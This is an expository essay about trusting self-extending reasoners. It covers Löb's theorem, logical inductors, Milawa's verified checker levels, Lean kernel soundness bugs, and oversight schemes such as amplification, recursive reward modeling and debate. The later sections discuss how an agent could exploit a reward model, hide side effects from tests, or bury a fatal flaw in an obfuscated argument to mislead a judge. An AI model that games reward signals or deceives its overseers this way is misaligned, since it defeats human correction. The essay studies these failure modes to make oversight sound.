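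Demski also describes an agent that proves a difficult statement, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later. The agent can infer that it once proved the statement, but by Löb's theorem it cannot in general infer the statement from this. Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act on a claim if it can prove the claim, or prove that it is provable, or prove that it is provably provable, and so on. This works for the notebook, but it does not let the agent rely on a copy of itself, because the agent cannot tell how many layers of "provable" the copy's reasoning involves.

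Another approach, as in proof-carrying code, is to keep the checker outside the system that changes. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that each change a program makes to itself carry a proof, so that people can still establish properties of the whole system. If one unchanged checker tests all these proofs, no version of the program has to prove that the next version's checker can be trusted.

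### Trust based on probabilities

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which is about proof, does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to get around the Löbian obstacle runs into almost the same procrastination paradox.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) introduced the logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day as it receives more proofs from a theory such as PA. Each probability acts as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. To count as a logical inductor, the program must set prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

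Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors come to trust their future probabilities. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will give a statement a probability above 70% on some later day, then under that supposition it gives the statement a probability of at least about 70% today. The error shrinks towards zero as the days pass. The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "the later probability is above 70%" with one that changes gradually from false to true around 70%. This avoids trouble from self-referential sentences such as "today's probability for this sentence is below 50%", whose probabilities settle towards 50%.

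This kind of self-trust is much weaker than a reflection principle. A logical inductor that learns from PA never becomes certain that PA is consistent, because PA neither proves nor refutes this. The inductor also depends on its starting theory, so if it learned from the false theory B, its probability for ¬E would approach 100%. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

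Demski and colleagues study tiling for agents that maximize expected utility. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in.

If the agent chooses a complete policy in advance, with a response to every possible observation, it gains nothing from self-modification as long as results depend only on outward behaviour. This is because for every policy that includes self-modification, there is one without it that produces the same behaviour. But this agent has already planned all its future actions, so the theorem does not show how it could trust a successor it cannot predict.

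Demski and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that chooses one action at a time and knows how it will make later choices, but not what they will be. They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if several strong assumptions hold. Each modification can change the response to only one observation and cannot trigger another modification. The agent must also expect its choices to fit together, and its estimate of how well its later choice will turn out must be at least as high as if it already knew the best choice. They compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

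*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the last assumption. If the estimate falls short by at most ε, the agent expects to gain at most ε by modifying itself, so the proof does not magnify the error.

In all these theorems, the expected utilities come from the agent's own beliefs. An agent with false beliefs can satisfy every assumption and not want to change itself, much as the consistency progression from B never reaches a contradiction. The theorems are about whether an agent's design lasts, so someone still has to show separately that the design is good.

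### Does accepting a theory commit anyone to its reflection principle?

A theory cannot prove its own reflection principle, so people need some other reason to adopt it. Feferman's reason was that accepting the starting theory already implies accepting the larger ones. The philosopher Walter Dean named this the implicit commitment thesis and criticised it.

A natural argument for the thesis is that all the axioms are true and each rule leads from truths to truths, so every theorem is true, by induction on the length of proofs. Brauer sees two drawbacks. First, the argument needs a theory of truth, and it fails on some popular ones. Second, where it succeeds, the reflection principle is a theorem of the original theory plus the theory of truth, so the commitment is explicit and the question becomes why anyone should accept the theory of truth.

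Dean objects that some views about the foundations of mathematics justify a particular theory but nothing stronger. He calls such a theory epistemically stable. One of his examples is William Tait's account of finitism, which allows only reasoning about finite objects and methods of calculation. Another is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA has a special status because it captures what people can know about numbers from their grasp of numbers alone. If someone can reasonably hold such a view, accepting a theory does not commit everyone to its consistency.

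Brauer replies with a version of the thesis based on certainty. Suppose you have no mathematical reason to doubt a theory's axioms, under a description you understand. To doubt the axiom Prov(φ) → φ, you would need a plausible scenario in which φ follows from the theory's axioms but is false. At least one of those axioms would then be false too, and you have no reason to think any of them could be. Brauer argues that this version does not apply to Tait's finitist, who accepts no single description of the whole theory. He concedes that Isaacson's view defeats the fully general thesis but thinks a slightly weaker one survives.

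This argument is strong when each assumption is certain but weak when each is only very likely, because small doubts add up. Someone who is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 independent assumptions should be only about 37% sure that all of them are true.

As a compromise, Nicolai and Piazza argue in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories* that accepting a theory commits us only to a minimal "semantic core", such as the statement that its axioms are true. Adding this statement to the theory need not let us prove that all its theorems are true, because that proof uses induction on statements about truth. Someone who holds one of Dean's foundational views can therefore accept the core without accepting a reflection principle, while others can accept both.

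In *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022), Łełyk and Nicolai argue that minimal assumptions about commitment lead to uniform reflection, and that justification for believing the axioms carries over to uniform reflection. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) extends the result to theories in other languages, using the idea that theories should have matching commitments if they translate into each other in a suitably strong sense.

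A simple example shows how weak assumptions can have this effect. Suppose accepting a theory commits us to the truth of its axioms, and rewriting the theory in a provably equivalent form doesn't change our commitments. We can rewrite any theory so that all its theorems count as axioms, so we are committed to the truth of all its theorems. An opponent of the thesis can deny that commitments survive such rewriting. A supporter has to require that the equivalence be provable, because PA* from Turing's trick has the same axioms as PA if all numbers have P, yet accepting PA gives no reason to accept Con(PA*).

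Leon Horsten argues instead that using a theory presupposes its reliability, so people may be entitled to believe a reflection principle without proving it. Halbach objects that this is too bold, since the theory A is consistent but incompatible with its own consistency statement. He adds that logicians have made serious mistakes even in formulating the rules of logic, and that in an exam he would not accept Horsten's shortcut in place of a proof.

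Dean's statement of the thesis excludes A and B by requiring ω-consistency, meaning that a theory never proves P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on while also proving that some number lacks P. Halbach rejects such restrictions because people would have to be able to tell whether a theory meets them. But if the thesis covers every theory that people might accept, accepting a consistent theory can commit someone to a contradiction. Halbach calls this the overthinking objection. It implies that before accepting a theory, people should check that both the theory and the whole progression built on it are consistent.

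*Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) applies a similar idea to theories of truth, counting their axioms as trustworthy only if somebody has proved them consistent with their own reflection principles. B would fail this test because it contradicts uniform reflection, but C would pass if the test used only one round of reflection. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove this about itself, so the proof needs assumptions beyond the theory being tested.

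## Proof checkers that have extended themselves

A verifier can also extend itself without adopting a new axiom, by installing a new checking program after proving that the program accepts only statements provable from the original rules. Jared Davis built a proof checker called Milawa that extends itself ten times in this way, and described its design in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009). Davis and Myreen later verified Milawa down to the machine code in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2015).

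### Milawa's kernel

Milawa's logic deals with whole numbers, symbols and ordered pairs. Almost all of its functions also run as programs in a simple dialect of the programming language Lisp. The kernel is 1,700 lines of this Lisp. About half of it is the original proof checker, Level 1, which accepts a proof only if every step is an axiom, an earlier theorem or the result of a primitive rule. The rest handles four commands:

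- `verify` checks a proof and records the theorem.
- `def` defines a recursive function, meaning one that may call itself.
- `witness` defines a function that picks an object with a given property, if there is one.
- `switch` replaces the current proof checker with a new one.

Even a definition can make the logic inconsistent. If the kernel accepted f(x) = 1 + f(x), then f(0) would equal 1 + f(0), but Milawa proves that nothing equals 1 plus itself. Users must therefore prove that each recursive function always finishes. They do this by assigning an ordinal below ε₀ to every call and showing that the ordinal gets smaller each time the function calls itself.

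### The fidelity claim

Before the kernel carries out a `switch`, the user has to prove a statement called the fidelity claim, using the current checker. Put simply, the claim is that whenever the new checker accepts a proof, there is a Level 1 proof with the same conclusion. The kernel then uses the new checker to check all later proofs, including the one needed for the next switch.

Löb's theorem does not block this proof, because the claim ends with "there is a Level 1 proof of the conclusion", not "the conclusion is true".

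The claim is about a mathematical function, but the kernel runs a program, so a proof of the claim would be useless if the program behaved differently from the function. The kernel therefore creates both from the same definition and prevents users from redefining its own functions.

### Following one new rule

One of the rules that Level 2 adds is the commutativity of "or", which leads from A ∨ B to B ∨ A, where ∨ means "or". Level 1 has no such rule but can get the same result from two of its primitive rules. The first allows any formula of the form ¬A ∨ A. The other, called Cut, leads from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C to B ∨ C. The derivation is:

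1. A ∨ B, which we already have.
2. ¬A ∨ A, by the first rule.
3. B ∨ A, by Cut, with A in place of C.

Davis wrote a function that takes any proof of A ∨ B and adds steps to derive B ∨ A. Three theorems about the function show that its output has the structure of a proof, that the conclusion is B ∨ A, and that Level 1 accepts the output if it accepts the input.

The Level 2 checker never runs this function. For a commutativity step, it only confirms that the step relies on one earlier proof and that the two halves of the formula are swapped. The three theorems guarantee that the longer proof exists.

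Level 2 has 26 new rules of this kind. Some save more steps than the commutativity rule does. Regrouping the parts of a longer "or" formula, for example, takes eight steps at Level 1 and one at Level 2. The Level 1 proof of Level 2's fidelity claim involves 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes. About 80% of the definitions and theorems are general groundwork unrelated to the new rules.

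### Eleven levels

Davis wanted the last checker to accept the work of powerful proof-finding methods as single steps. One such method, rewriting, repeatedly replaces expressions with simpler ones that earlier theorems have proved equal. A Level 1 proof that all these methods are reliable would have been far too large, so Davis added nine levels between Level 1 and Level 11. The Level 11 program found proofs of all the fidelity claims before anyone had reason to trust it. Davis then translated the proof about each level into one that the level below could check.

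Davis and Myreen illustrate the effect with a proof that Milawa's evaluator, which can reduce "the factorial of 5" to 120, gives correct results. They built this proof at each level and measured its size in ordered pairs, the units that make up Lisp data:

| Level | New kinds of step | Size (million pairs) | Checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primitive rules only | too large to build | – |
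| 2 | Basic rules for "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for later levels | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Tracking assumptions during rewriting | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | Core method for splitting into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | Full case splitting, with clean-up | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Rewriting with a record of the main steps | 171 | 1,430 |
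| 9 | Rewriting without a record | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | The same, for rules with conditions | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining methods | 27 | 163 |

The attempt at Level 1 failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Between Level 2 and Level 11, the checking time fell from almost nine hours to under three minutes. The gain at each level depends on the proof. Level 6, for instance, helps little with a proof that relies mainly on rewriting.

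Extending the checker takes a lot of computing time and storage. The fidelity proofs together contain 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems and take up 8.4 gigabytes. Checking them takes five days on the runtime, the software that runs the Lisp code, that Davis and Myreen verified. An ordinary Lisp system is about eight times faster.

### Shorter certificates, no new theorems

Every formula that Milawa accepts at Level 11 also has a Level 1 proof, so the added levels don't let it prove anything that its original rules cannot. They do ease the limit on certificate length. Level 1's rules were strong enough to prove the example theorem, but the available hardware could not handle the Level 1 proof.

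Adding levels requires no new assumptions about the logic. Suppose everything Level 1 accepts is true. Level 1 accepted the fidelity claim for Level 2, so everything Level 2 accepts has a Level 1 proof and is therefore true. Level 2 accepted the fidelity claim for Level 3, so that claim is true as well. The same reasoning continues up to Level 11 and would work for a thousand levels.

This reasoning would fail if the original logic were merely consistent. The theory PA + "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but it proves that every formula has a proof in PA. It could therefore prove the fidelity claim for a program that accepts everything. If a kernel built on this theory switched to that program, it would accept 0 = 1, which it would never have accepted before.

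PA + Con(PA) can prove theorems that PA can't, and it can also shorten the proofs of theorems PA already proves by far more than Milawa's levels can. Gödel's speed-up theorem says that there is no computable limit on such savings when moving to a stronger kind of arithmetic. In 1971, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published a short argument that also covers adding a single axiom.

For Con(PA), the argument starts by supposing that a program can use the length of any proof in PA + Con(PA) to calculate a maximum length for the shortest PA proof of the same statement, if PA proves it. For any sentence χ, the statement "Con(PA) or χ" has a short proof in PA + Con(PA), because Con(PA) is an axiom there. The program would give a maximum length for this statement's shortest PA proof, so we could find out whether PA proves it by checking every possible proof up to that length.

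PA proves "Con(PA) or χ" exactly when PA + "PA is inconsistent" proves χ. If there were such a limit, we could therefore decide, for every χ, whether PA + "PA is inconsistent" proves χ. No program can decide this for a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, so there is no such limit.

There is a computable limit on how much Milawa's Level 11 can shorten proofs. Given any length, a program can list all the certificates of that length that Level 11 accepts and search for a Level 1 proof of each conclusion. If the fidelity claim is true, every search succeeds, and the longest proof found sets the limit. A consistency axiom can therefore shorten proofs more than any fixed Milawa level can, but using it requires trusting an axiom that PA cannot prove.

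### What users of Milawa still have to trust

Since each level answers to Level 1, users have to trust Milawa's logic, the kernel, the runtime and the hardware. Davis and Myreen checked the first three with a separate proof assistant called HOL4. They proved that:

- Milawa's logic proves only true statements.
- The kernel's source code follows that logic.
- Their runtime, Jitawa, runs the kernel correctly.

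Together, these results show that Milawa running on Jitawa can prove only true statements, however anyone uses the `switch` command. HOL4 can prove this because its logic is stronger than Milawa's. Milawa could not have proved it alone, by Gödel's second theorem.

This work moves part of the trust to HOL4. The proof also relies on a mathematical description of the processor's instructions and on a small unverified C program that allocates memory and handles input and output. No proof can rule out a hardware fault. Davis recommends checking proofs on several computers, ideally with different designs and from different factories, so they are less likely to share a flaw.

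Milawa's own approvals could not have replaced this outside check. Davis compares a prover that verifies itself to a person answering the question "Do you ever lie?" For example, one of Level 1's rules derives A ∨ B from B. If its code did not check that B was the conclusion of the earlier step, anyone could take a proved formula and derive C ∨ C for any C, and from that C itself. This faulty Level 1 would accept every formula, including the fidelity claim for any new checker. The fidelity claims would even be true, because they state only that the faulty Level 1 accepts whatever the new checker accepts.

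### Bugs in Lean's checkers

Faults in real proof checkers are usually harder to find, but AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, as Breitner recounts. On July 22, a release note from Lean (2026) described a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug to get a proof of any statement accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, a tool Lean launched in June that exports a proof and rechecks it in an isolated environment.

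The bug behind the false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture also got past comparator, according to the release note that Lean (2026) published six days later. The "disproof" also passed the main independent checker, nanoda. De Moura explains that this took two unrelated bugs. The official kernel skipped part of certain complicated definitions. Nanoda inspected that part, but an older version failed to check one type name. The proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that the kernel skipped. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the kernel bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

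A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over the kernel's code for these definitions. An additional checker adds little protection if it shares the existing one's mistakes.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) uses the Collatz case to argue against storing complete proofs for other programs to recheck. He knows of no instance in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work when your own breaks down. He prefers an approach pioneered by Robin Milner, in which the programming language ensures that only the rules of inference can create theorems, so proofs don't need to be stored.

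Two days later, De Moura reported several cases of the kind Paulson had asked for. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* documents another case. To save time, the kernel gives expressions short numerical codes. In several versions of Lean, the kernel could treat two different expressions with the same code as equal and construct a faulty rule for a definition. Replaying the proof in an affected kernel produced the same faulty rule. Checkers that constructed the rule in their own way rejected the proof.

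Nanoda has had bugs of its own. Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* defines the whole numbers with a wrong rule for recursion. A checker should construct the correct rule and compare the imported one with it. If it compares the imported rule with itself, it will accept any rule. Nanoda accepted a proof of a contradiction in this test until its developers fixed the bug.

All these exploits came from people looking for bugs or from tests built to expose them. They show that independent checkers can catch errors that the official kernel misses, but no checker in these cases saved anyone from believing a false theorem. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. The risk could still grow as agents write longer proofs that nobody reads.

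Lean's developers have responded by making independent checks easier. De Moura describes how, since version 4.35.0, a single command can recheck a project with the official kernel and four others. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, whereas the ordinary version might give a wrong answer without warning.

### Checkers with proofs of their own reliability

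The longer-term remedy is a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. In 1979, before Milawa, Martin Davis and Jacob Schwartz argued that users of a practical proof checker would need to add new rules of inference and should first have to justify them by proof. More recent projects mostly verify a checker with fixed rules. Mario Carneiro's Metamath Zero, for example, has a small checker and aims to prove, in its own format, that the checker's machine code meets its specification. As with Milawa, such a proof is convincing only if something other than the checker also confirms it.

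*Lean4Lean* (2024) describes lean4lean, a checker also by Carneiro, written in Lean so that Lean can prove theorems about it. The work had by then exposed one soundness bug, and Carneiro planned to use it to justify future changes to the kernel. But in July 2026 lean4lean's consistency proof did not yet cover the kind of definition that the Collatz "disproof" exploited. De Moura expects that completing that part of the proof would have revealed the bug behind the "disproof".

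Breitner took a different route to con-leche, the verified Lean checker that later accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He first tried a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system based on sets. Within a few weeks, it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but justifying every step made it too slow. Davis had faced the same problem with proofs that spell out every primitive step.

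Con-leche avoids this overhead because its justification is a single proof completed in advance. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads, using about 30% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel.

The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, much as one Milawa level checks the next. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, but it does not show that the official kernel would accept the same theorems.

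Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC is consistent with an added axiom stating that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are extremely large infinite sizes. But consistency alone would not guarantee that Lean's theorems about numbers are true. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show that Lean's logic and this extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Anyone who trusts the set theory on such statements therefore has the same reason to trust Lean's logic on them.

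A correct algorithm can still give wrong answers if the software that compiles or runs it has a bug. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that the Lean and Rust compilers have the same bug, so a proof that passes both checkers is well protected against such errors.

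Lean's developers are also simplifying the official kernel. Breitner makes the same changes in con-leche and repairs its consistency proof each time. If a change introduced a contradiction into the logic, the repair should fail, which would alert the developers.

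## How amplification and recursive reward modeling make an overseer stronger

Users of a proof checker can approve its replacement by proving a theorem about it. People who judge legal contracts or transit plans cannot do the same, because nobody has written exact rules for judging them. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling are two ways to strengthen an overseer without such rules. In both, people use models they have already trained to help train the next ones.

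### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe an algorithm by which a human expert H trains a model X to answer questions. It repeats two steps:

1. Amplification: H splits a question into subquestions, copies of X answer them, and H combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
2. Distillation: X learns to predict H's final answer from the original question alone.

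H and the copies of X together form the amplified overseer, written Amplify(H, X). To save H's time, a second model, H′, learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and then produces the training data in H's place. In practice these processes run in parallel, but they are easier to follow as separate rounds.

Suppose five people sit in numbered seats and all move whenever a bell rings. The moves are 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 1. Where will the person in seat 1 be after four bells? H can look up any single move, but has time for only two lookups or subquestions.

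In the first round, X answers at random, so H ignores it. H cannot answer the question about four bells, but can answer questions about two. For someone starting in seat 1, for example, the lookups give seat 3 and then seat 5. X learns from many such answers where anyone will be after two bells.

In the second round, H asks X where the person in seat 1 will be after two bells, and X answers seat 5. H then asks where someone in seat 5 will be after two more, and X answers seat 4. H therefore answers seat 4, and X learns to answer four-bell questions directly. A third round covers eight bells, and n rounds cover 2ⁿ, though H never asks more than two questions at a time.

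Christiano and colleagues used a larger version of this task in their experiments, with a hand-written program in place of H. They hope to use the method for questions without a checkable answer, such as which of two transit system designs is better. H might ask about usefulness, cost and risks, and split the question about cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as how much extra cost better service is worth. X has to learn these judgements from how H combines the answers, because there is no other standard to learn from.

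Beth Barnes explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that the model trained in the second round imitates a tree of helpers two levels deep, and that each further round makes the tree deeper. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. But X may find the answers in a completely different way, without working through the tree.

### Recursive reward modeling

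*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from a method that trains a reward model and an agent. People give feedback on the agent's behaviour, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. The agent then learns by trial and error to behave in ways the reward model scores highly.

This works only if people can judge the results. For harder tasks, Leike and colleagues propose training a series of agents. People train the first agent, A₁, without help. They then use A₁ to help them evaluate A₂'s results, A₂ to help with A₃'s, and so on.

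One example of recursive reward modeling is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and grading thousands of novels would take people far too long, so they first train assistants to summarise a plot, check the grammar or describe how a character develops. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and people can judge the results directly. People then use the assistants' reports to grade whole novels. A reward model learns from the grades, and the agent learns from the reward model.

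The method relies on evaluation being easier than production. Leike and colleagues point out that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it, though also asking for an explanation usually helps. People must also divide up the evaluation without leaving anything out. If no assistant checks whether the novel's plot makes sense, the novelist agent isn't rewarded for making it coherent.

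Leike and colleagues regard recursive reward modeling as a form of iterated amplification that uses a reward model instead of imitation. This change matters because an imitator tries to match its overseer, whereas an agent trained on rewards may find solutions its overseer would never have thought of. Some of these will be better than the overseer's own, but others will exploit mistakes in the reward model.

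### Why training gives no fidelity claim

In amplification, the trusted base consists of H's way of splitting questions and combining answers, the facts H can look up, and the training process. In recursive reward modeling, it consists of people's judgements, their way of dividing up the evaluation, and the training process. Both methods extend the base by letting the newly trained model help judge the next one. They rely on an informal argument, backed by tests, that training preserves good behaviour, rather than on a soundness proof.

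Before Milawa switches to a new checker, the user must prove that every formula the new checker accepts has a proof in the original system. The matching claim for amplification would be that, for every question, the new model gives the answer the amplified overseer would have given.

Training cannot establish this claim, because it uses only a finite number of questions. Two models can agree on all of them and disagree on others, so the claim can be true of one model and false of the other. If a model matches the overseer on 10,000 randomly chosen test questions, we can be 95% confident that it disagrees on fewer than about 0.03% of questions of the same kind. A million subquestions could still include almost 300 wrong answers, and the bound doesn't apply to questions of other kinds.

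If H′ stands in for H, the claim becomes a precise statement about two programs. Someone might hope to prove it, but it is usually false. Christiano and colleagues found in their experiments that X was always less accurate than the amplified overseer it was learning to imitate, so the two must have answered some questions differently.

### The inductive argument

Supporters of these methods rely on a weaker claim about alignment. A model is aligned if it behaves as its users intend. The argument has three premises:

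- The first model is aligned.
- A person working with aligned assistants is an aligned overseer.
- A model trained by an aligned overseer is aligned.

It follows by induction that the model is aligned after every round. Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, lists the last two premises among the properties the scheme seems to need. It adds that some people must be able to improve their abilities without limit by delegating to assistants. Leike and colleagues make a similar argument, on the condition that errors do not build up from one agent to the next.

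This inductive argument has the same form as the proof that every theory in a progression is true. But deduction preserves truth exactly, whereas nobody has defined alignment precisely enough for a comparable proof. The induction is valid, so the dispute is about its premises and about whether amplification makes the overseer more capable at all.

### Whether people can split hard tasks into easier ones

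Amplification needs H and several copies of X to do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues argue that a small improvement is enough, because X can still learn from a team of ten copies that does only 10% better than one. The copies can also work one after another, and they avoid the office politics of human teams. But small improvements may not add up to a large one. If the first round improved performance by 10% and each later round by half as much as the one before, the total improvement would never reach 22%.

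Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, doubts that some ideas can be divided among workers. In his example, each worker has one day, which is enough to learn algebra but not calculus. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that depends on calculus. They could do it by carrying out the steps of an intelligent program that none of them understood, but then their own judgement would play no part in the result.

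Christiano (2016), in *Capability amplification*, had already raised the similar problem of how people who each had one day and knew no calculus could write a good textbook on general relativity. The understanding would have to be spread across many people, which Christiano admitted sounded hard. In reply to Yudkowsky, he called it an empirical question and proposed looking for simple tasks about which he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions.

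A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that a relay of scientists with a week each could probably match any human achievement, because each would have time to learn what the others had found. The commenter did not think this would work with ten minutes each, unless the scientists worked like transistors in a machine. The reply was that people can divide the knowledge among themselves. For example, if a theory has to satisfy two constraints, a different person can keep track of each.

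Some tasks cannot be divided. Christiano gives an artificial example in which a person's brain contains a random table with a yes or no for every string of bits. The only way to look up an entry is to read the string to the person at one bit per second. If each question has a time limit of N seconds, nobody can look up strings longer than N bits, however many rounds of amplification there are. A judgement about a long contract would face the same limit if it depended on one person reading the whole document.

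### Whether aligned assistants make an aligned team

Yudkowsky disputes the second premise, arguing that a system made of aligned parts may not be aligned as a whole. Suppose a group of good people operate a computer by hand, each changing one symbol at a time. None of them can tell what the program is doing, so their good intentions don't affect what it does.

Christiano agrees, but says the argument for amplification does not depend on aligned parts always making an aligned whole. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because some process within it optimizes for the wrong thing. The plan is therefore to start with weak models that contain no such process, combine them without creating one, and repeat. In the later discussion, Christiano clarified that this was a goal that had not yet been achieved.

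A team of aligned assistants can create such a process by accident. Suppose H asks for 100,000 plans and chooses the one the assistants rate highest. Some plans may get high ratings only because they exploit the assistants' blind spots, and the larger the search, the more likely H is to choose one of these. Yudkowsky expects a large enough team to run into this problem, and Christiano agrees that amplification works only if it avoids harmful optimization of this kind. The second premise therefore needs an extra condition on how the team works, and H needs a way to tell whether the team meets it.

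### Whether training preserves alignment

Yudkowsky finds amplification interesting because an exact imitation of a good person would be just as good as that person. But imitating a person exactly may be harder than outperforming them, just as people are much smarter than pocket calculators yet cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. He argues that a system able to imitate a person exactly would have to be extremely powerful, and that its developers would need to trust it before amplification began.

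If a model imitates H inexactly, the kind of error matters. The model would probably be safe if it were just like H but slightly less intelligent. But if people merely can't tell it apart from H, it might differ in any way they fail to notice.

Yudkowsky calls a related difficulty the "X-and-only-X" problem. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test whether it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out mobile phone signals. Training on test results rewards solving the cube but does not penalize a hidden side effect.

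Christiano does not expect exact imitation either, and proposes two other safeguards. One is informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer uses information about the model's internal workings to check its actions for hidden side effects. The other is a set of techniques for finding situations where the model would behave especially badly, or showing that none exist. He hopes the remaining mistakes will make models less competent but not misaligned, and concedes that the approach would probably fail if either safeguard proved impossible.

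*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which a person assisted by the model inspects the model each time the training target changes. The person and model together are more capable than the model alone, so a weak overseer doesn't have to approve a stronger system. But the team depends on the model for its extra ability, so a flaw in the model could also weaken the inspection.

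The third premise is harder to defend for recursive reward modeling, because the agent's training searches for behaviour that scores highly. Leike and colleagues call this possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling. They recommend that people keep giving feedback during training to correct the reward model when the agent starts to exploit it.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Even if each model makes few mistakes, a single mistake can ruin a large argument. This problem became clear in work on recursive debate, in which one debater splits a claim into subclaims and an opponent chooses one to challenge. They repeat this until they reach a subclaim simple enough for a person to judge. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that in tests with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated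 arguments problem.

They give an example from logic, which works as follows in a slightly simplified form. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks an unrelated statement B that neither debater can settle, and splits F into two claims:

- If B is true, then F is true.
- If the claim above is true, then F is true.

The two claims together imply F, and exactly one of them is false. If B is true, the first claim is false. If B is false, the first claim holds automatically, so the second is false.

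The debater then splits both claims the same way, using new statements in place of B. A true claim splits into two true claims, and a false one into one true and one false. After 20 levels there are 1,048,576 claims, and only one is false. The opponent knows that F is false but does not know which claim to challenge. A judge who checked 1,000 claims at random would find the false one less than 0.1% of the time.

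A judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, but Barnes and Christiano could not find a general way to tell obfuscated arguments about physics from honest ones, since honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. They think the problem may limit amplification as well. In amplification, an obfuscated argument splits a question into subquestions, some of which the model cannot answer. H cannot always tell such a split from a good one without working through the whole tree.

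### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent does not have to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice then chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim in the next round, and so on until a person judges the last one. If the next round shows that Alice was right about Bob's error, she gains points and Bob loses the same number.

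Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 25% chance of being false. If Alice hides the flaw again in the same way, each subclaim in the next round has only about a 6% chance of being false, and after five rounds the chance is below 0.1%. Alice can't exploit the flaw because she can't find it either. Whichever subclaim she chooses is very likely to be true, as Bob's probability already implies.

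Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer all her own subclaims and her argument is stable. They also prove that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who on average prevents her from profiting from false claims. Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice if each claim has few subclaims, but the bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and over a billion for ten.

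An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubt about its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being changed, the conclusion has at most a ρ·ε chance of changing. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support the drug is 4-stable, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. A claim that requires all of its q subclaims to be true is only q-stable, because a single error can overturn it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that their method takes less work than checking the full argument when ρ is much smaller than q.

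If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim, so the method gives up some completeness to protect soundness. But this protection holds only on average, and it assumes that human judgement is right in the last round and that training finds good strategies for both debaters. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three co-authors found and fixed the mistake.

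### What a weak checker can verify in principle

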